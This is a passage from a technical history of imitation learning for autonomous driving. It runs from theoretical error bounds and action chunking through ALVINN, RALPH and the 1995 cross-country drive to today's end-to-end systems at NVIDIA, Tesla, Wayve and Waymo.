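with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether a run lasts 40 seconds or 40 minutes. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so the bound grows linearly with T instead of quadratically.

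The logarithmic penalties for the steps of a demonstration add up to the penalty for the whole demonstration, so training fits complete runs instead of isolated steps. The proof bounds the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Until they first disagree, they produce the same run, so this probability is the same whichever is driving. The change from familiar to unfamiliar situations therefore adds no further factor of T.

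The result depends on three assumptions. The policy must use the same rule at every step, as ALVINN did. The expert must always choose the same action in the same situation, which no human driver does. For experts that vary at random, the required number of demonstrations can again grow with T². Finally, the candidate policies must include the expert's exact policy, which Bagnell had considered generally far too strict an assumption. It is hard to believe that a network with four hidden units could match a person's policy exactly.

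Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method, DAgger included, can improve on the result for every class of policies. They also found that policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fell no further behind the expert as the runs grew longer. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measured data in labelled situations instead of complete demonstrations. By that measure, an interactive method needs less data than cloning if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. This measure is more relevant when a person has to label each situation by hand.

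### Steering on a continuous scale

Steering angle is continuous, so a policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. A policy that is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step may drive perfectly well, but it still disagrees with the expert at every step, which makes the guarantee from whole-run agreement useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead and found a much worse worst case. They studied systems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both with no control and under the expert's control, and policies that have no memory, respond smoothly to the current situation, and are random only through noise that doesn't depend on the situation, if at all. For any method that learns such a policy from the expert's runs alone, there is a system on which the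 ratio of the error in use to the training error grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. At 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the expert's demonstrations. In a simplified version, a deviation x becomes either ρx + u or −ρx + u at the next step, where ρ is greater than 1 and u is the policy's correction. A correction of u = kx multiplies the deviation by k + ρ in one system and by k − ρ in the other. No value of k keeps both factors between −1 and 1. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, because the expert never deviates. In the full construction, doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but a policy that did nothing would fail to copy the expert elsewhere.

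Several changes to the assumptions remove the problem. If the learner knows how the system responds, it can consider only policies that keep the system stable. If the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out over nearby situations, and the expert recovers from disturbances, plain cloning multiplies the training error by a factor that grows only in proportion to T. But if the system may be unstable when left alone, every method that relies only on the expert's runs has exponential error growth in the worst case.

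Steering falls between these cases. A car that points slightly away from its lane keeps drifting if the driver holds the wheel straight. At 20 metres per second, an error of one degree moves it about 35 centimetres further sideways every second, so the deviation grows steadily but not exponentially. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to its steering, and Pomerleau built that knowledge into his labels. His shifted images added the range of views that a careful driver's recordings lack. The 2025 lower bound therefore applies more to a network trained on plain recordings than to ALVINN.

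In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed two common remedies. In action chunking, the policy outputs several successive actions from one observation, and the robot carries them out before using a new observation. If the system is stable when left alone, long enough chunks keep the total error within a fixed multiple of the training error for any T. Direct steering does not meet this condition. A system that outputs a path for a separate controller to follow may come closer, since such controllers can stabilise a robot's response to position commands.

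The other remedy, noise injection, adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands on some runs but records the commands the expert intended. The disturbances never enter the labels, so nobody has to switch the learning off, as they would with the deliberate swerving that Pomerleau rejected, but the method is still dangerous in traffic. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single round of such data can keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is smooth and the expert can recover. With a simulated running robot, noise injection did about as well as repeated rounds of expert labelling. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse, because its early policies produced poor runs.

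### Results from 2026

Action chunking worked for more reasons than the theory had given. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested it on 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did at least as well as chunking, so the benefit on these tasks did not come from making fewer decisions per run. Elsewhere, chunking had a further advantage because it combined predictions from observations of different ages, much as an ensemble of policies would.

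The controller that carries out a policy's commands also affects how the policy's errors grow. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed robots whose policy sends target positions to a simple feedback controller. The bounds on failure were loosest for stiff, weakly damped controllers and tightest for compliant, heavily damped ones. A lower error on held-out recordings therefore does not always mean fewer failures.

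*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examined policies that divide a continuous action into a fixed set of values. Some learned divisions reproduce the expert's data accurately but cause much larger errors when the policy is used, because a small change in the situation can make the action jump. Smooth policies built on simple bins avoid this problem, and ALVINN's hill of activation had served the same purpose.

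Most of these results are worst cases or upper bounds, so they do not show how often errors grow in practice. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked how an action error spreads from individual states of chunked policies. The error clearly died out in few states, and growth was common where the rate could be determined. The growth levelled off over longer periods, so a single exponential rate would overstate the eventual damage. The paper recommends training policies explicitly on deviations they must recover from, because ordinary imitation does not reliably teach recovery. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also attributes failures of imitation to causes such as gaps in the data and distribution shift, rather than to supervised learning itself.

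## From ALVINN's replacement to end-to-end driving, 1995 to 2026

ALVINN never became a general driver because each of its networks worked on only one kind of road. When the road changed, the van often strayed off it, and ALVINN's record highway run ended where the road changed width. Pomerleau noted in 1992 that even doubling a road's width, with nothing else changed, would require a new network, whereas a programmer could tell a conventional program to look for the same edges in a different place. At forks, the steering could swing between the branches until the van left the road, and even a network that settled on one branch had no information about which one led to the destination.

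### A map and a measure of confusion

Pomerleau, Jay Gowdy and Charles Thorpe first supplied the missing information with a map. A person drove the route once while the van recorded the road's position every metre and used the laser range finder to locate landmarks such as mailboxes. Someone then added trigger lines across the road on the map. When the van later crossed a line, the map program sent a message, for example to slow down or to switch from the one-lane network to the two-lane network. At intersections, the map program steered the van itself. Using this system, the van drove half a mile through a suburb from one house to another, passing three intersections and several parked cars, and stopped one metre from its target.

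The method worked only on routes that someone had already driven and annotated. It also needed an accurate position for the van, but the inertial navigation system drifted by about 1% of the distance travelled, or 8 metres over that half mile, unless the landmarks corrected it.

To depend less on the map, Pomerleau looked for a sign that a network was confused, and he found one in the shape of its output. A network on a familiar road produced a clean hill of activation around one steering direction. On an unfamiliar road the hill lost its top, and at a fork it split in two. His program found the ideal hill that best fitted the actual output and added up the squared differences,

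E = Σ_i (a_i − d_i)²,

where a_i is the total input to output unit i before the S-shaped function and d_i is the input that the ideal hill would require. He measured the inputs because the S-shaped function flattens out near its limits and so hides the loss of the hill's top.

Pomerleau then had a person drive while he recorded E and the difference between the network's steering and the driver's. Across trials on different types of road, the correlation between the two averaged 0.82. For networks trained to activate a single output unit with no hill around it, the correlation was only about 0.3.

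The van could slow down when E was high. A sudden jump in E indicated an intersection, so the van could find its place on a rough map and choose the peak that matched an instruction such as "turn right". It completed a 400-metre course with three intersections this way. When several networks ran side by side, the system followed the one with the best-shaped output, and if the camera signal failed, it switched to a network that used the laser.

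Some unfamiliar scenes went undetected. Pomerleau took a network trained on unbroken lane lines and showed it an image missing a long piece of the right-hand line, as might happen at an exit. The output hill was slightly closer to ideal than on a normal image. Going straight ahead was reasonable, but nothing in the output indicated a possible exit. He therefore developed a second measure, which ran the hidden units' values backwards through their weights to reconstruct the input image. The hidden units could represent only familiar features, so the reconstruction filled in the missing line, and comparing it with the camera image revealed the gap.

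These measures told the system when to distrust a network, but someone still had to train a network for every kind of road.

### RALPH

By 1995 training took about two minutes, which was fast for a neural network. But Pomerleau (1997) pointed out in *System and method for estimating lateral position*, a patent filed in July 1995, that this was too slow for a vehicle moving at 55 miles per hour. At that speed, a vehicle travels 1.8 miles in two minutes.

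Retraining was an even greater problem in Carnegie Mellon's work for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, on a device to warn drivers who were drifting off the road. NHTSA's *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1995), written by the project team, noted that ALVINN could give no warnings while it retrained. It also had to learn from a driver who was steering correctly, but the drivers who most needed a warning might be drowsy or inattentive. A library of pre-trained networks had only limited success. Poor visibility was a smaller concern. On images the team had altered to simulate fog and rain, ALVINN stayed accurate until visibility fell below about 300 metres.

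Todd Jochem, who worked with Pomerleau as a doctoral student, gave a similar account twenty years later. According to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015), Pomerleau had taken ALVINN about as far as it could go by late 1994. He felt that its training speed and performance kept it from driving well on all roads in all weather. He had an idea while driving down the Rocky Mountains with Thorpe in a snowstorm, and decided to "junk ALVINN immediately and start over". Between January and the spring of 1995 he built RALPH, the Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler, which soon matched ALVINN on local roads.

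RALPH had no neural network and did not learn to steer from a driver. It took the image of a strip of road about 7 metres wide, usually from 20 to 70 metres ahead, and resampled it to 30 by 32 pixels, the size of ALVINN's image. The resampling removed perspective, so lane lines that converged in the camera picture became parallel. RALPH then tried several possible curvatures. For each one, it shifted the rows of the image sideways to undo the supposed bend, moving the distant rows furthest, and added up the brightness in each column. The right curvature made the lines vertical, so the totals changed abruptly from one column to the next, while a wrong one smeared the lines across several columns and made the totals change gradually. RALPH chose the curvature with the sharpest changes.

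RALPH also used the column totals to find the van's position in its lane. It compared them with a template, a row of 32 totals recorded when the van was in the centre. The sideways shift that best aligned the two was proportional to the van's distance from the centre.

A new road therefore required 32 new numbers, whereas an ALVINN network with four hidden units had 3,960 weights, not counting biases. The driver could centre the van and press a button, and RALPH would store a new template in less than a tenth of a second. It could also prepare one by itself from the road 70 to 100 metres ahead, assuming the curvature stayed nearly constant, and switch to it when the van got there. This took about two seconds.

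Like ALVINN, RALPH could use oil stains, ruts or the edge of the pavement when there were no painted lines. Unlike ALVINN, it did not have to learn from examples on each new road that useful features run parallel to the road, because Pomerleau had written that assumption into the program. The neural-network work didn't stop entirely, and *Life in the Fast Lane* (Jochem and Pomerleau, 1996) described its extension to lane changes and intersections.

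### Who steered across America

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Jochem crossed the United States in Navlab 5, a converted Pontiac minivan, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". According to the CMU Robotics Institute, the RALPH program steered while the two researchers handled the throttle and brake. *Rapidly Adapting Machine Vision for Automated Vehicle Steering* (Pomerleau and Jochem, 1996) also presents the drive as a test of RALPH. Popular accounts often credit ALVINN instead. *The Neural Network That Drove Across America*, for example, describes the minivan as equipped with ALVINN.

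The best-known figure from the trip, 98.2%, has two definitions. Crowe and Jochem gave it as the share of the distance that the van drove autonomously, 2,797 of 2,849 miles. In the report for NHTSA, it is the share of 2,850 miles on which RALPH's steering agreed with the driver's. The team counted a disagreement when following RALPH would have changed the sideways acceleration by at least 0.04 g. At 25 metres per second on a straight road, that corresponds to an arc with a radius of about 1,600 metres. The definitions are compatible if the researchers let RALPH steer and took over when it went wrong, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) describes. But the figure would then not reflect any small errors that they let pass.

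A significant part of the failures occurred on ten miles of new, unpainted highway in Kansas, which the van reached at night. In daylight, RALPH had followed a similar surface by the edge of the pavement. It had the most trouble in city traffic, because other cars hid the markings. RALPH could often detect that it had lost the road and alert the driver. AssistWare Technology had helped to develop RALPH and was one of the trip's sponsors. Pomerleau and Jochem spun off the company to market a version that warned commercial drivers when they left their lane.

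### Learned steering returns

Ten years after RALPH, LeCun, Muller and colleagues revived the idea of learning to steer directly from images with a small off-road robot called DAVE. Their 2005 paper, *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, describes a 50-centimetre truck with two cameras. A person drove it by remote control over many kinds of terrain, going straight when the way was clear and turning when an obstacle came near, so the recordings contained many avoidance manoeuvres. The network had six layers and was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image. The truck avoided obstacles at up to 2 metres per second, but a later NVIDIA paper reported that it crashed about every 20 metres on average in difficult surroundings.

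That paper, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, brought the approach back to public roads. The team collected about 72 hours of driving and selected the parts where the driver stayed in a lane. Three cameras were mounted behind the windscreen, with the left and right ones providing off-centre views. Software simulated further shifts and rotations by treating everything below the horizon as flat ground, as Pomerleau had done. The team labelled these views with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

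The trained network had about 250,000 parameters and used one camera. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without an intervention. Its early layers had learned to respond to road edges, even though the training data had no labels for them.

ChauffeurNet, from Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, learned to plan a path rather than steer directly. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained it on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was an overhead drawing of the scene, made from a map and the output of separate perception software. To teach it to recover from errors, the team took a recorded path, moved a point in the middle by up to half a metre, changed the car's heading there and fitted a smooth path back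 to the original. Some of these altered paths led to collisions or left the road, so training also penalised those outcomes directly. In simulation, networks trained by imitation alone got stuck or hit parked cars in situations that the full version usually handled. ChauffeurNet also drove a real car on a test track, but the team acknowledged that it did not yet match conventional motion planning.

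ALVINN's influence on the first two systems is well documented. LeCun and colleagues compared DAVE with ALVINN and listed the differences, including DAVE's stereo cameras and convolutional network. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that Pomerleau's work had inspired theirs in many ways. ChauffeurNet's designers cited ALVINN as an early road follower. Their altered paths resemble Pomerleau's shifted images, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they took the idea from him.

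### Old failures in larger networks

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) tested much larger networks, trained to imitate recorded driving, in a simulated town with traffic. More recordings did not reliably improve the driving, because most of them repeated the same ordinary situations. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could also drive very differently. A network that received the car's speed sometimes never moved off again after a stop. In the recordings, a stationary car usually remains still in the next image, so the network could learn that zero speed means no acceleration.

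De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this kind of mistake causal confusion in their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example was a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light can predict braking almost perfectly without attending to the pedestrian ahead. When the imitator drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts braking. The extra information therefore made the policy worse. They proposed training policies that could ignore different parts of the input, then using a few trial runs or questions to the expert to find out which parts mattered.

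ALVINN had made much the same mistake with roadside grass. An even closer parallel is the brightness signal that the 1989 network fed back to itself, which Pomerleau set at random early in training to keep the network from copying it. ChauffeurNet's training similarly hid the car's past motion in half of the examples, because the network could otherwise predict the next movement by continuing the last one. The risk of copying arises whenever a network receives a record of its own recent behaviour, so the similarity doesn't show that the later researchers took the idea from Pomerleau.

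### What the companies train as a whole

In 2024 Tesla moved its driver-assistance software for city streets to what its release notes called a single end-to-end neural network, trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the software, described a second network that generates views from all the car's cameras in response to the driving network's actions. Tesla can use it to test the driving network in closed loop and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions.

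In 1992, Pomerleau doubted that reinforcement learning would suit outdoor driving, because one mistake could wreck the vehicle. A system told only that it had left the road also could not determine which of its actions, or which part of the image, was to blame. The British company Wayve addressed the first problem by using a safety driver on a quiet road. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues rewarded a network for the distance the car travelled before the driver took over, and it learned to follow a 250-metre lane in a handful of attempts. For harder situations, Wayve built *GAIA-2* (2025), a model that generates driving video from several camera views and lets engineers specify the car's actions, the weather and the behaviour of other traffic.

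NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a network that writes out a short explanation of the scene and plans a path. It learned first from human driving, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded good reasoning and agreement between the explanation and the path. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that only planned paths. The driving software that NVIDIA announced for Mercedes-Benz cars in January 2026 runs a conventional safety system alongside the learned system, so it is not purely end-to-end.

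Waymo keeps more structure inside the learned system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large networks that pass learned signals to each other, so they can be trained together, from sensors to planned path. The networks also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo trains its simulator and an automatic critic, which looks for poor driving, from the same underlying model. Engineers use the cases the critic finds to train better behaviour, then test the result in the simulator.

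In all of these systems, a policy learns to recover from its own simulated or real mistakes, as in DAgger, and from mistakes invented in advance. The comma.ai team still trained networks with shifted images, as well as in a learned simulator.

### One network or several parts

Bojarski and colleagues argued for end-to-end training because people choose intermediate goals, such as finding lane lines, that are easy to understand but do not guarantee the best driving, even when met perfectly. Elluswamy added that a fixed boundary between perception and planning discards information. His example was two groups of birds by the road, one about to cross and the other staying where it was. A car should wait for the first group and pass the second, but a programmer would struggle to define in advance the signal that perception should send to planning. He also argued that hand-written rules could not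 cover the many small trade-offs in driving, such as whether to cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, argued the opposite in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Driving requires extremely low error rates. They constructed problems in which an end-to-end learner needs exponentially more examples than one that trains meaningful parts separately. If a system must recognise several objects and then combine the answers, labels for each object give it far more to learn from than a single label for the final decision. The proof shows that such problems exist but not that driving is one of them, and it assumes that engineers have chosen the right parts. RALPH gained its speed from a well-chosen assumption of this kind, but it lost the road in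 Kansas when darkness hid the features it depended on.

Waymo argues that a hybrid helps with checking as much as with learning. Engineers can test a planned path against explicit objects and roads, which also make large-scale simulations easier to run and score. Waymo also objects to relying on end-to-end training alone, because a path produced directly from pixels has no such intermediate check. Tesla answers that an end-to-end network can still produce descriptions of the scene for engineers to inspect, without making its decisions depend on them. The companies still disagree about whether an independent part of the system should be able to reject the network's plan.
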